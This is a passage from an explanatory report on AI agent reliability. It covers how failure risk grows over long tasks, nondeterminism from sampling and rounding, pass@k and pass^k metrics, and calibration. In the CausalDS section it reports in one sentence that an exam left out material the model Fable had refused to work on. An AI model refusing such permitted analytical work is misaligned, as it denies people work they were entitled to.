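| Second model | gpt-oss-20b | 48 and 96 | 31.5 points (26.0 to 36.7) |

The prefix assumption, that success on the first steps of a task doesn't depend on how many steps follow, failed in all four experiments. In the pilot, 697 of 800 runs got the first 24 steps right when the task ended there, but only 573 of 800 did when it continued to step 48. In the replication with recommended settings, results for the shorter and longer tasks hardly differed until step 18. The failure rate over steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% when these were the last steps and 13.4% when more followed.

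The longer lists caused most of the drop in accuracy. With Qwen3-8B, doubling the lists while still asking for 24 results lowered accuracy by 11.5 points, even though the extra entries added only 144 tokens to the prompt. Asking for 48 results instead of 24 from the same long lists lowered it by another 1.3 points, which is within the margin of error. With gpt-oss-20b, doubling the lists lowered accuracy by 16.9 points, and asking for 48 results lowered it by another 11.4. Some of the long gpt-oss-20b runs gave no readable answer, but even if all of those were counted as correct, the total loss would be at least 22.8 points.

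The checkpoints also show how the hazard changed within a run, without relying on the prefix assumption. If the second half of a 48-step task were no riskier than the first, the share of runs with all 48 steps right would be at least the average across tasks of the squared success rate over the first 24 steps. The actual share was 50 to 63 percentage points below that average for Qwen3-8B, and 13 points below the equivalent average for gpt-oss-20b on 96-step tasks. The hazard therefore rose on at least some tasks. But in all five comparisons on Qwen3-8B, methods that used only final outcomes gave a steeper rise than the checkpoints did, because their estimates also included the extra difficulty of the early steps.

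When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct 24th value and asked for steps 25 to 48 as a new task, its failure rate returned to the level of a short task. Splitting a long task can therefore remove much of the added risk, if there is a way to check the intermediate result.

These results come from two open models doing arithmetic without tools, and nobody has run the same test on agents. For benchmarks that already repeat their runs, Zhao recommends also recording whether each run is still correct at a checkpoint chosen in advance, and including tasks of different lengths that start the same way. The tasks need not appear at both lengths. When Zhao randomly assigned half the tasks to each length, Zhao could still detect the failed assumption in every split of the replication and in 76% of the splits of the experiment on causes.

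### Why long tasks may be harder from the start

Human working time may be a poor measure of a task's length for an agent. Nguyen and Fithian found that the difficulty of METR's tasks for AI hardly changes between 2 and 30 human minutes, then rises steadily with the logarithm of the time. Increasing an agent's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Success rates also barely fall between 2 and 30 minutes, so the hazard per human minute looks close to zero in that range, whatever the agent is doing during the run.

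*5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks*, a post whose author draws on experience at METR, offers several explanations that don't involve accumulated errors. Long tasks may require more judgment, because a month-long project lacks the clear standard of success that a ten-line function has. They may also need specialised knowledge that the model lacks, though the author doubts that this matters much on METR's tasks. In either case, the task could be too hard from the start, and the agent's risk of failure would not depend on how far it had got.

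Other explanations in the post concern progress through a run. More steps give more chances for random mistakes, which by itself would produce a constant hazard. Long runs may also put models in situations they didn't encounter in training, or fill their input with their own mistakes, either of which would make the hazard rise. The post also suggests that models are bad at managing time and computing resources, and stick with a failing approach when they should change it. According to the post, random failure can't be the full explanation, because models have different time horizons in different fields.

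METR's November 2026 update gives some support to the explanation based on judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). That shows a weakness on open-ended work, but it doesn't explain failures on METR's older long tasks, which programs could score automatically.

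### What a 50% horizon says about 99% success

Zhao's objection changes the explanation for METR's curve but not the curve. A company that gives an agent a similar mixture of easy and hard tasks will still see that mixture's average success rate, whether or not the risk of failure falls during any one task. So Ord's warning that agents may do worse on short tasks than a half-life suggests still holds.

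The data don't show how much shorter the 99% horizon is than a constant hazard would imply. Zhao's fit for Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 11 hours. Extending METR's curve with the fitted slope gives a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds, while a constant hazard with the same 50% horizon gives almost ten minutes. METR publishes no 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

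The curve is fitted to short and long tasks together, so a few unexpected failures on easy tasks can also change the estimate for very long ones. When Barry, in the analysis for METR, replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, its 80% horizon almost doubled, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the better record on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper. An estimate of 99% success depends even more on the assumed curve.

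How fast a horizon grows may be easier to predict than how long it is. The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at nearly the same rate, and METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. If they all double every 3.6 months, the 99% horizon will reach the present 50% horizon in about 22 months with a constant hazard, or about 31 months with a Weibull shape of 0.7. This assumes that progress makes agents less likely to fail by the same factor on tasks of every length, which nobody has measured at 99%.

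A low average also doesn't rule out very high success on particular tasks. GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third of the tasks near its 50% horizon. METR ran each task only a handful of times, which is too few to establish a 99% success rate on any of them. But a company could run its own tasks many more times to find the ones its agent completes dependably.

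## Why the same request can give different results

A task can give different results even when the model, the harness and the request stay the same, which is why running it many times is informative. Some of this variation is deliberate, since models pick their words partly at random. The rest comes from rounding in the arithmetic and from the websites, tools and people that an agent deals with during a run.

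### Drawing the next token

To write one token, a language model calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software running the model turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. A setting called the temperature controls how strongly high scores dominate the draw. If token i has score z_i and the temperature is T, the probability of that token is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T)

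where the sum covers the whole vocabulary.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which a model's two most likely next tokens were "know", at 49.75%, and "have", at 43.91%. If these are the probabilities at temperature 1, they become 56% and 44% at temperature 0.5, and 78% and 22% at 0.1. At temperature 0 the temperature formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score, which here is always "know".

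A reasoning model may sample thousands of tokens before it answers, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. If one run samples "know" where another samples "have", the two may still reach the same answer by different routes, or one may use a method that fails.

The random numbers for the draw are calculated from a starting number called a seed. The same seed produces the same text if the probabilities are also the same. Users of commercial models can seldom count on this. According to *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025), most providers either offer no control over the seed or don't keep results the same when their infrastructure changes.

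### Why users often can't set the temperature

Many current reasoning models no longer accept a temperature of 0. *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the error message for a request with a temperature of 0.2: "Only the default (1) value is supported." LiteLLM, which makes software for calling models from many providers, reports that OpenAI also rejects requests to GPT-6 Astra that set a temperature. OpenAI let GPT-5.4 users set a temperature only when they switched reasoning off. Users can't switch reasoning off in GPT-6.1 Sol, where the lowest setting is "low".

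Anthropic removed the temperature setting in Claude Opus 4.7, along with two settings that exclude unlikely tokens from sampling. The blog post *Opus 4.7 Breaking Changes, Bedrock GA & Vision Guide* (2026) warns that old code with a non-default temperature now gets an error. OpenRouter passes requests on to other companies' models, and its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* explains that the service ignores the temperature setting for Claude 5 Sonnet. A program that sets the temperature to 0 for that model through OpenRouter will keep running, but the model will sample its words, and some users may not notice.

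Developers probably restrict the temperature because of how they train these models. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, and training favors the attempts that succeed. This only works if the attempts differ, so the model has to sample. The developer then knows most about how the model behaves at the temperature used in training. This explains why a developer would recommend one temperature, but not why it would forbid the others. A user in the forum thread objects that being a reasoning model isn't a valid reason for the restriction.

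The restriction also makes it harder to compare old and new models. Rabanser and colleagues turned off one source of variation in the other models they tested, but could not do so in reasoning models without the setting. This difference may account for part of the slow progress in consistency.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Results vary even when users can set the temperature to 0. Potatmitis and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 Nano repeatedly with several prompting strategies at temperatures of 0, 0.35 and 0.7, and the scores varied about as much at 0 as at 0.7. Some of the strategies may make random choices of their own, so this test doesn't show how much of the remaining variation comes from arithmetic.

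Arithmetic can cause variation because computers round after every addition, so the total can depend on the order. BF16, a 16-bit number format that many language models use, can store 1 and 1.0078 but nothing in between. Yuan and colleagues give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in this format:

(0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 = 1.0078

(0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027 = 1

The exact total is 1.0043, which is slightly closer to 1.0078 than to 1. In the second line, neither small number is large enough on its own to change the total from 1, so both are lost.

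A model adds up long lists of numbers for every token, and a graphics processor (GPU) divides each list among many cores. Yuan and colleagues thought the order of the additions varied because of how the GPU schedules this work. Horace He rejected this explanation in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025. When the same GPU multiplied the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times, every result was identical to the last bit.

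The article identifies the number of requests the server is handling as the main cause. Servers process requests from many users in batches that grow and shrink with traffic, and the software divides up the additions in the way that is fastest for the current batch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a two-core processor. With one request, each core takes half of the list of numbers to add, and the total is (a + b) + (c + d). With four requests, each core handles whole lists, and the total for each list is ((a + b) + c) + d. A user's result can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server, even though their requests are not part of that user's input.

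### A thousand identical requests

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature 0. It received 80 different responses, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

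The lab then replaced the kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on the GPU, with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 texts were now identical. The new kernels are slower because they can't adapt to the batch size. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the new kernels, and 42 seconds with an improved version.

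### How one token changes a long answer

Rounding changes a token only where two candidates are almost tied. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* that at about 1% of positions, the leading token was at most about 10% more probable than the next one. Running the same model on a different type of GPU typically changed the ratio between the two probabilities by about 6%.

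Together, these figures imply that changing the GPU would alter roughly 0.3% of tokens. The compounding formula then gives a 45% chance of at least one change in a 200-token reply and over 99% in a 2,000-token reply, which is why long reasoning texts are so likely to differ. In the group's tests at temperature 0, 31% to 100% of problems produced different texts on different GPUs, depending on the model and benchmark.

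Once one token differs, the outputs quickly diverge because the model is now continuing a different text. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a busy server. The two outputs for each request usually matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most pairs hardly matched at all.

Yuan and colleagues measured what this does to accuracy. They ran four models at temperature 0 on 12 hardware setups, which differed in the type of GPU, the number of GPUs and the batch size. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 setups, in percentage points, for BF16 and for the more precise 32-bit format FP32:

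| Model | AIME 2024, BF16 | AIME 2024, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.2 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.7 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The study's best-known figure, 9.2 points, exaggerates the usual effect. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, and deciding each result by coin toss would give a standard deviation of 9.1 points. The model presumably solves some problems almost every time and others almost never, so its scores should vary less than that. Chance probably raised the figure, since the study used only 12 setups. The results on MATH500, which has 500 problems, are a better guide, and they put the effect at 1 to 2 points for the reasoning models.

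More precise arithmetic makes these changes rarer but can't eliminate them. Cooper and colleagues found that making the rounding errors ten times smaller makes changed tokens about ten times rarer, with no point at which they stop. FP32 also doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16.

The text of a response can change without changing the final answer. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-30B-A3B on 1,319 school mathematics problems at temperature 0 under three levels of server load. The text changed on 790 problems, but the final answer changed on only 33. Accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%, so someone looking only at the score would have noticed almost nothing. Changes in the text may affect an agent more than these figures suggest, because a different sentence halfway through a run can lead to a different command.

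### Variation from the surroundings

An agent's input includes everything its tools return, and much of that changes from one run to the next. A web search may find a page that wasn't there yesterday. A database may take too long to reply, so the agent gets an error message instead of a customer record. If an agent sends two requests at once, the replies may arrive in either order. Rabanser and colleagues also list malformed replies and data fields in a different order. Making the model's arithmetic repeatable doesn't prevent these differences, because the model's input has changed.

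A change in the date alone can change a model's output. The standard prompt format for Llama 3.2 includes the current date, so when Cooper and colleagues ran tests over two days, the prompts differed slightly. This produced differences on up to 37.6% of problems, which looked like the effect of changing the GPU until the group held the date constant.

Simulated users are another source of variation in tests. In τ-bench, a language model plays the customer. It may give its booking number in its first message in one run and only after two questions in the next, so the agent has to handle a different conversation. Agents that work in teams also face different inputs from run to run, because each agent's output is part of another's input.

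The effects of an unreliable assessment can spread through a run in the same way. Some of the strategies that Potatmitis and colleagues tested explore several partial solutions and use an evaluator to choose which to continue. In the Game of 24, replacing this evaluator with one that was always right raised scores and made them vary less between runs.

Variation in the model and variation in its surroundings also amplify each other. If one changed token alters a search query, the agent reads different pages, and its runs then differ in content as well as wording.

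### Would determinism solve the problem?

A deterministic model, one that always returns the same output for the same input, can still be undependable. In results from Xin and colleagues, the deterministic mode of SGLang, a widely used program for running models, produced identical texts at all three levels of load. Its accuracy was 93.6%, so it got the same 84 problems wrong every time.

Most of the mistakes in the standard mode weren't due to server load either. The model got 83 problems wrong at the lowest load, and only 33 answers changed between loads, so at least 50 of those mistakes stayed the same throughout. Determinism would have made the changing answers repeatable, but not necessarily correct.

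Determinism can also make it useless to retry an agent after a failure, because a deterministic agent would fail in exactly the same way. But determinism doesn't require temperature 0. Xin and colleagues sampled 512 texts at temperature 1 with fixed seeds and reproduced every one exactly, even when the other requests in the batch changed. A company could use the same method and choose a new seed for each retry.

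But a fixed seed only hides the uncertainty. If an agent succeeds with seven seeds out of ten, choosing one of the seven makes it look perfect on that request. The next customer will word the request differently, perhaps writing "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription" (an example from Rabanser and colleagues), and the agent may then fail with the same seed. Their tests found that rewording can lower accuracy considerably. Tiny rounding errors can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, so a changed word certainly can. Determinism guarantees the same reply only to exactly the same input, and exact repeats are rare in live use.

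The guarantee in CoRun, the system Zhao and colleagues built, also holds only while the model, hardware, software and division of work between GPUs stay the same. A provider update can therefore change the results of a system that is deterministic on any given day.

The slowdown it caused used to be a strong argument against determinism. When Gond and colleagues added one deterministic request to ten ordinary ones in SGLang, the whole batch had to use slower kernels, and output was 415 tokens per second, compared with 931 for 11 ordinary requests. Their system generates all text at full speed, then rechecks only the requests that need to be repeatable, in batches of a fixed size. CoRun keeps most of the fast kernels and pads each batch with dummy entries to keep its size constant.

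The slowdown from making output deterministic has since fallen much further. Detent, which Xin and colleagues presented in November 2026, takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard software, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the existing deterministic modes. Its speed depends on tuning it for the expected traffic. One test took more than four times as long with settings meant for another kind of traffic as it did with the right ones.

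### What exact repetition is good for

Determinism is most useful to the people who build and inspect these systems. Suppose an engineer edits one sentence of a prompt, reruns 200 test cases and gets a different result on 12. On an ordinary server, some of those 12 results might have changed without the edit. With a deterministic model and a fixed test environment, the edit must have caused all 12 changes. The engineer still can't conclude that the edit is an improvement, because a trivial change of wording would also have altered a few results.

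Auditors benefit for a similar reason. Cooper and colleagues point out that finance, healthcare and law need to be able to reproduce a model's exact response. A saved trajectory records what an agent did, and if the system is deterministic, an auditor can also rerun the saved input to confirm that the model produces that output. To check a two-year-old decision this way, the company would normally have to keep the old model, the old software and hardware of the same type. Cooper and colleagues have removed part of the hardware requirement by writing kernels that give identical results on three generations of Nvidia GPUs for the largest group of calculations.

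Replaying an agent's run also requires the saved replies from its tools. With these, an engineer can take the agent back to the step before a mistake without, for example, charging a customer's card a second time. The replay is exact only while the agent makes the same tool calls as before. Once the engineer corrects the mistake, the agent may make a new call that has no saved reply.

Repeatable arithmetic can help in training too. In reinforcement learning, one program generates the model's attempts and another recalculates their probabilities, and small differences between the two can ruin the training. In one experiment by Xin and colleagues, a small reasoning model's score on AIME 2024 fell from 29.2% to 8.5% during training. Training stayed stable when both programs used identical arithmetic. A statistical correction can also work, and Thinking Machines Lab used one to prevent a collapse.

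Nearly all of these benefits go to people who run the model themselves. Customers of a hosted reasoning model usually can't fix the temperature, the seed or the batch size. They can save every trajectory, but they can't make the model produce the same one again.

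## Measuring how often a model repeats its success

Customers of a hosted model usually can't make it repeat a run exactly, but they can measure how often it repeats a success. They run the same task k times and work out one or more of three probabilities:

- pass@k: at least one of the k runs succeeds.
- majority-of-k: more than half of the k runs succeed.
- pass^k: all k runs succeed.

With a single run, all three equal accuracy. As k grows, pass@k can only stay level or rise, and pass^k can only stay level or fall. If each run of a task succeeds independently with probability p, then for that task

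pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

and the figure for a whole benchmark is the average over its tasks.

OpenAI researchers used pass@k in 2021 to evaluate models that write code. τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, introduced pass^k in 2024. According to *Beyond pass@1*, GPT-4o completed 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks when it attempted each one once, but only 25% of them eight times out of eight.

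### Estimating the measures from a few runs

Testers don't know the true p for a task, only that an agent succeeded in c of n runs. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, point out that raising the observed rate c/n to the power k overstates pass^k. For example, the erratic refund agent has a 10% chance of failing on each attempt. If testers run each task once, nine tasks in ten will have an observed success rate of 100%, so this method gives a pass^8 of 90%, while the true figure is 43%.

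The unbiased estimate looks at every possible group of k runs among the n and counts the groups that contain only successes:

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. Suppose an agent solves a task in four of five runs. The five runs form ten possible groups of three, and four of those groups contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 40%. The shortcut gives 51%. The estimate is right on average because every group of k runs has probability p^k of containing only successes. The matching formula for pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k). Both formulas need at least k runs of each task.

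For larger k, Tironi and colleagues estimate how success rates are distributed over the whole benchmark and calculate pass^k from that distribution. They tested the method on mathematics and science questions with 80 recorded runs each. Using ten runs per question, it estimated pass^60 with an average error of 4.9 percentage points, compared with 12 points for the shortcut. The estimates are still imprecise when the benchmark is small. With 30 tasks and five runs of each, the 95% intervals were 25 to 30 points wide.

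### Why accuracy does not determine pass^k

The next table adds a third refund agent to the two that both score 90%. This mixed agent succeeds every time on half of its tasks and 80% of the time on the other half, so its accuracy is also 90%.

| Agent | pass^8 | Majority-of-8 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Mixed | 58% | 97% | nearly 100% |
| Erratic | 43% | 99.5% | nearly 100% |

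Accuracy only sets limits on pass^k. An agent with accuracy a has a pass^k of at least a^k, when all tasks are equally hard for it, and at most a, when it always or never solves each task. Where it falls between them depends on how success is spread over the tasks. For two runs the relation is exact: pass^2 equals a² plus the variance of the success rate across tasks. (Once accuracy is known, pass^2 therefore contains the same information as outcome consistency, which equals 4 × pass^2 − 4a + 1.)

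As k grows, pass^k approaches the share of tasks on which the agent never fails. That share is 90% for the predictable agent, 50% for the mixed one and zero for the erratic one.

GPT-4o had an accuracy of 61% on τ-bench and completed 25% of tasks eight times out of eight. The second figure would have been only 1.9% if all the tasks had been equally hard for it, and 61% if it had either always succeeded or always failed at each task. The actual 25% means that it could do a fair number of tasks almost every time.

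METR's agents seem closer to the predictable end, since in 83% of their sets of repeated runs, the runs all succeeded or all failed. Zhao cites an analysis of how long a task can be if the agent has to succeed four times out of four. This requirement made the 50% horizon 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter on average, which would cut a one-hour horizon to about 25 minutes. If all tasks of the same length were equally hard, that one-hour horizon would shrink to about 11 minutes (on METR's curve with β = 1).

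### Half the tasks, five different runs

In *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) published results that show how much one coding agent's success varied across repeated runs. Their benchmark has 16 programming scenarios, each with a neutral and a rude simulated user, for 32 cases in total. They ran each case five times with GLM-5.1, a model they chose because it could finish many scenarios but was inconsistent enough to reveal variation. The agent passed the automatic checks in all five runs for 15 cases, in only some runs for 16, and in none for the remaining case.

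The published counts are enough to work out both measures for every k up to five:

| Runs (k) | pass@k | pass^k | pass^k if all cases were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.5% | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| 2 | 85.3% | 59.7% | 52.6% |
| 3 | 91.6% | 53.1% | 38.1% |
| 4 | 95.0% | 49.4% | 27.6% |
| 5 | 96.9% | 46.9% | 20.0% |

This agent can do nearly everything by one measure and slightly less than half by another. Some of the 15 perfect cases may also be due to luck, since an agent with an 80% chance of success on each attempt passes five times in a row about a third of the time.

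The overall score barely reflected this. The group's quality index, which averages the automatic checks with five ratings by a judge model, had a standard deviation of only 0.94 points out of 100 over the five runs, because successes that turned into failures were roughly offset by changes in the other direction. A developer who repeated the benchmark and compared only the totals would have concluded that the agent was stable.

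Majority-of-5 was 72%, almost the same as accuracy. Taking the majority helps on tasks the agent usually gets right and hurts on tasks it usually gets wrong, and here the tasks with mixed results were split evenly, with eight of each kind.

Half is a high share of mixed cases, but that is expected because the model was chosen for its inconsistent results. By comparison, OpenAI's Astra had mixed results on only two of 50 computer tasks.

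### Diagnosing failures in computer systems

The gap is more worrying in work where a wrong answer leads to a risky action. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested agents on simulated incidents in ITBench, a benchmark for running IT systems. The agent has to use alerts, logs and measurements to identify the component that caused the problem. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, found the cause at least once in 89% of incidents (pass@k), in most of its runs in 74% (majority-of-k), and in every run in only 51%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the gap between pass@k and majority-of-k was 32 points.

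Much of this variation came from the order in which the agents looked at things. When the group rearranged the investigation to go from symptoms to causes, without adding any information, majority-of-k improved by 14% to 70%, depending on the model. Agents that started in the wrong place tended to keep their first explanation.

The group then built a harness in which ordinary software decides which component to examine next, and the model judges one component at a time. When a judgment changes, the software has the model re-examine the neighboring components. On average, this raised the majority-of-k score sevenfold over the standard design, using a metric that penalizes both missed and wrongly identified causes. So the harness caused part of the inconsistency, and the models could do better without retraining.

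### Which failures come back

After a mixed result, whether another attempt fixes the problem depends on the kind of failure. Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026) found this with the data analysis tasks in *CausalDS*. Each task has a short story, usually with a table of data, and asks about cause and effect, such as how much irrigation increases soil erosion. The benchmark's software generated the data from a hidden model, so the correct answer is known exactly. Sometimes the correct answer is that the question can't be answered from the data.

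Twelve agents took a 100-task exam and a harder 200-task exam three times each. When an agent failed a task at least once, the same kind of failure occurred in all three runs at these rates:

| Kind of failure | Example | Recurred in all three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | An estimate or its margin of error is badly off | 51.9% |
| Reasoning | The agent claims to know an effect that the data can't reveal | 35.6% |
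| Tools | The run ends without a usable answer | 8.3% |

For comparison, if an agent had a 50% chance of failing each of these tasks, the failure would recur in all three runs in only 14% of cases. Retrying therefore works well for tool failures but poorly for bad analysis. In the most common analysis failure, the estimate was close but its margin of error was too narrow to include the true value. On one task, all eight leading models made this mistake in every run, so anyone comparing their answers would have found that they agreed.

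Some analyses changed completely between runs. On a task where the true effect was 0.42, Claude Opus 4.8 estimated 0.41, then 0.20, then 0.82, because it corrected for a confounding factor differently each time. This was an extreme case, and most single-number estimates hardly changed.

On the harder exam's 97 pass-or-fail tasks, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 tied on pass@3, each succeeding at least once in three runs on 90.7% of tasks. GPT-5.5 succeeded in all three runs on 63.9% of tasks, and Fable on 81.4%. Fable had a small advantage because the exam left out material that Fable had refused to work on in a trial. GPT-6 Astra did best, succeeding at least once on 94.8% of tasks and all three times on 86.6%. In a smaller test with ten runs per task, the gap between pass@k and pass^k stayed small for Astra but had grown large for GLM 5.3 and Qwen 3.6 35B by k = 5.

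### Thirty runs of everything

Three or five runs are enough to notice variation but not to describe it well. For ReasonBENCH, Potamitis and colleagues ran every configuration 30 times. They compared ten prompting strategies on one small model, GPT-4.1 Nano, and compared twelve models using one simple prompt. The six tasks include number puzzles, programming, science problems and writing sonnets.

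Their results show that rankings based on single runs can be wrong. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, the best strategy beat its closest competitor in 77% of head-to-head runs, and the best model beat its closest competitor in 88%. Someone who ran the two strategies once each would pick the wrong one almost a quarter of the time.

Potatmitis and colleagues also broke down the variation in scores on individual questions. About three quarters came from identified factors, mainly the benchmark, the difficulty of the question and how well it suited the system. Differences that affected a whole run, rather than particular questions, explained only about 1%. The remaining quarter, which had no identified source, probably includes questions that a system gets right in one run and wrong in the next. That would fit the steady total in AgentLens, but the group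 did not measure variation within single questions separately.

Cost also varied, and more expensive models were not always better. DeepSeek R1 cost the most of the twelve models and had the lowest average score. When the group raised the reasoning effort of three models, the models produced steadily more text, but the differences in quality were no larger than the variation between runs.

The group also counted runs that were both worse than the median in quality and above the median in cost. Cheap methods had none because they never cost more than the median, but expensive methods had some even when their average quality was good. A company that budgets from one trial may therefore underestimate both its bill and its error rate.

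### When variation helps

Variation between runs is useful when successful runs can be identified. Suppose a company uses the AgentLens agent with a perfect automatic check, retries after each failure, and gives up after five attempts. The success rate would rise from 72.5% to 96.9%. Since most tasks succeed on the first or second attempt, the company would need an average of about 1.6 runs per task.

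Real checks make mistakes, and these matter most on hard tasks. If a check accepts every correct result and 5% of wrong ones, 95% of the results that pass are correct when the agent succeeds half the time. That share falls to 69% when the agent succeeds one time in ten, and to 17% when it succeeds one time in a hundred. With enough retries, a result will eventually pass, but it may well be wrong. pass@k doesn't account for this problem because it is calculated as if the successful run can always be found.

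Failed attempts also have to be harmless. A coding agent can throw away a bad change, but a refund agent may already have paid the wrong customer. Jha and colleagues make a similar point about IT incidents, where checking a diagnosis means acting on it, and a repair based on a wrong diagnosis can cause damage. They add that inconsistent agents have drawbacks even when attempts are easy to check, since retries take time and the resulting code is harder to maintain.

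Without a check, the user gets the result of the first run. The company can still run the task several times and use the most common answer, if the answers are easy to compare. The success rate can then be higher than the majority-of-k score, because when the wrong answers all differ, the right one can be the most common even if fewer than half the runs produce it. This method fails when the runs make the same mistake, as they did with the margins of error in CausalDS.

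### Choosing a measure

The right measure depends on what happens to the runs:

| Situation | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| A good check exists, and failed attempts do no harm | pass@k, with k set to the number of attempts the company can afford |
| Several runs produce comparable answers, and the most common one is used | Accuracy of the chosen answer, with majority-of-k as a rough guide |
| Each request gets one run, and every failure counts equally | Accuracy |
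| The same task comes back regularly and has to work every time | pass^k, with k set to the number of repetitions |

Pass^k measures repeated success on the same task, though developers sometimes use it to describe a customer who sends k different requests. If those requests are a random selection, the chance that all of them succeed is a^k, where a is the average success rate, however success is spread over the tasks. All three refund agents would get through eight random requests without a failure 43% of the time. The predictable agent's pass^8 of 90% applies to a shop that sends the same kind of order every day. Most customers are somewhere in between, sending requests that are similar but not identical. To estimate their chances, a company has to group its test tasks by customer or type of request and count how often every task in a group succeeds.

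## Detecting mistakes while a run is under way

Retrying a failed task helps only if something detects the failure, preferably early. A refund agent that stops before paying the wrong customer loses a few minutes instead of the money. During a run, a warning can come from the model's stated confidence, its written reasoning, or a verifier, which is anything outside the run that checks a step or a result.

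### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated if about a fraction p of the answers it gives with confidence p are correct. If a model gives 1,000 answers, states 90% confidence in each, and gets 900 right, its calibration is perfect. But its confidence doesn't help anyone find the 100 mistakes, because every answer has the same score.

This model has no discrimination, since its scores don't rank successes above failures. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, which *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) explains as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. If ties count as half, the model's AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing.

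A second model also gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, but its confidence varies:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 500 | 5 |
| 95% | 200 | 10 |
| 80% | 200 | 40 |
| 55% | 100 | 45 |

It is also perfectly calibrated, and its AUROC is 0.86. Staff who check only its 100 least confident answers will find 45 of the mistakes, whereas 100 checks of the first model's answers would find about ten.

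The standard measure of calibration doesn't distinguish the two models. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts N answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its number of answers n:

ECE = Σ (n/N) × |accuracy − confidence|

Both models have an ECE of zero. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses constant confidence to illustrate why researchers should also report discrimination.

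Poor calibration is also easier to fix than poor discrimination. If a model is right only 90% of the time when it states 99% confidence, a company can learn this from past results and read 99% as 90%. This kind of correction changes the numbers but not their ranking, so it can't improve discrimination.

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found that similarly calibrated confidence signals can differ in usefulness. It compared stated confidence, agreement between repeated answers, and a signal read from inside the model. Their calibration errors of 0.036, 0.043 and 0.037 were statistically indistinguishable, but agreement had more than twice the resolution of stated confidence, meaning that success rates differed much more between its high and low scores. The exact ratio is uncertain because the three signals covered partly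 different questions. Agreement also requires several runs and gives no warning of a mistake that all the runs share.

Results also vary by subject. In *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026), nearly every method did badly on a set of medical questions, where high-confidence answers were hardly more likely to be right than low-confidence ones.

### How a threshold trades coverage for accuracy

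A company can release answers above a chosen confidence and send the rest to its staff. Yu, Li and colleagues define the two quantities involved in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026), a survey of 312 papers and company reports. Coverage is the share of requests that the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. For the second model above, the options are:

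| Lowest confidence released | Coverage | Requests sent to staff | Wrong answers released | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 100% | 0 | 100 | 10% |
| 80% | 90% | 100 | 55 | 6.1% |
| 95% | 70% | 300 | 15 | 2.1% |
| 99% | 50% | 500 | 5 | 1.0% |

Sending the first 100 requests to staff removes 45 wrong answers, while sending the last 200 removes only ten. With the model whose stated confidence is always 90%, a threshold releases either all of the answers or none.

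Where to set the threshold depends on how costly a mistake is. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, no answer earns zero, and a wrong answer loses L points. Answering with a probability p of being right then earns p − (1 − p)L on average, which is above zero only if

p > L / (1 + L)

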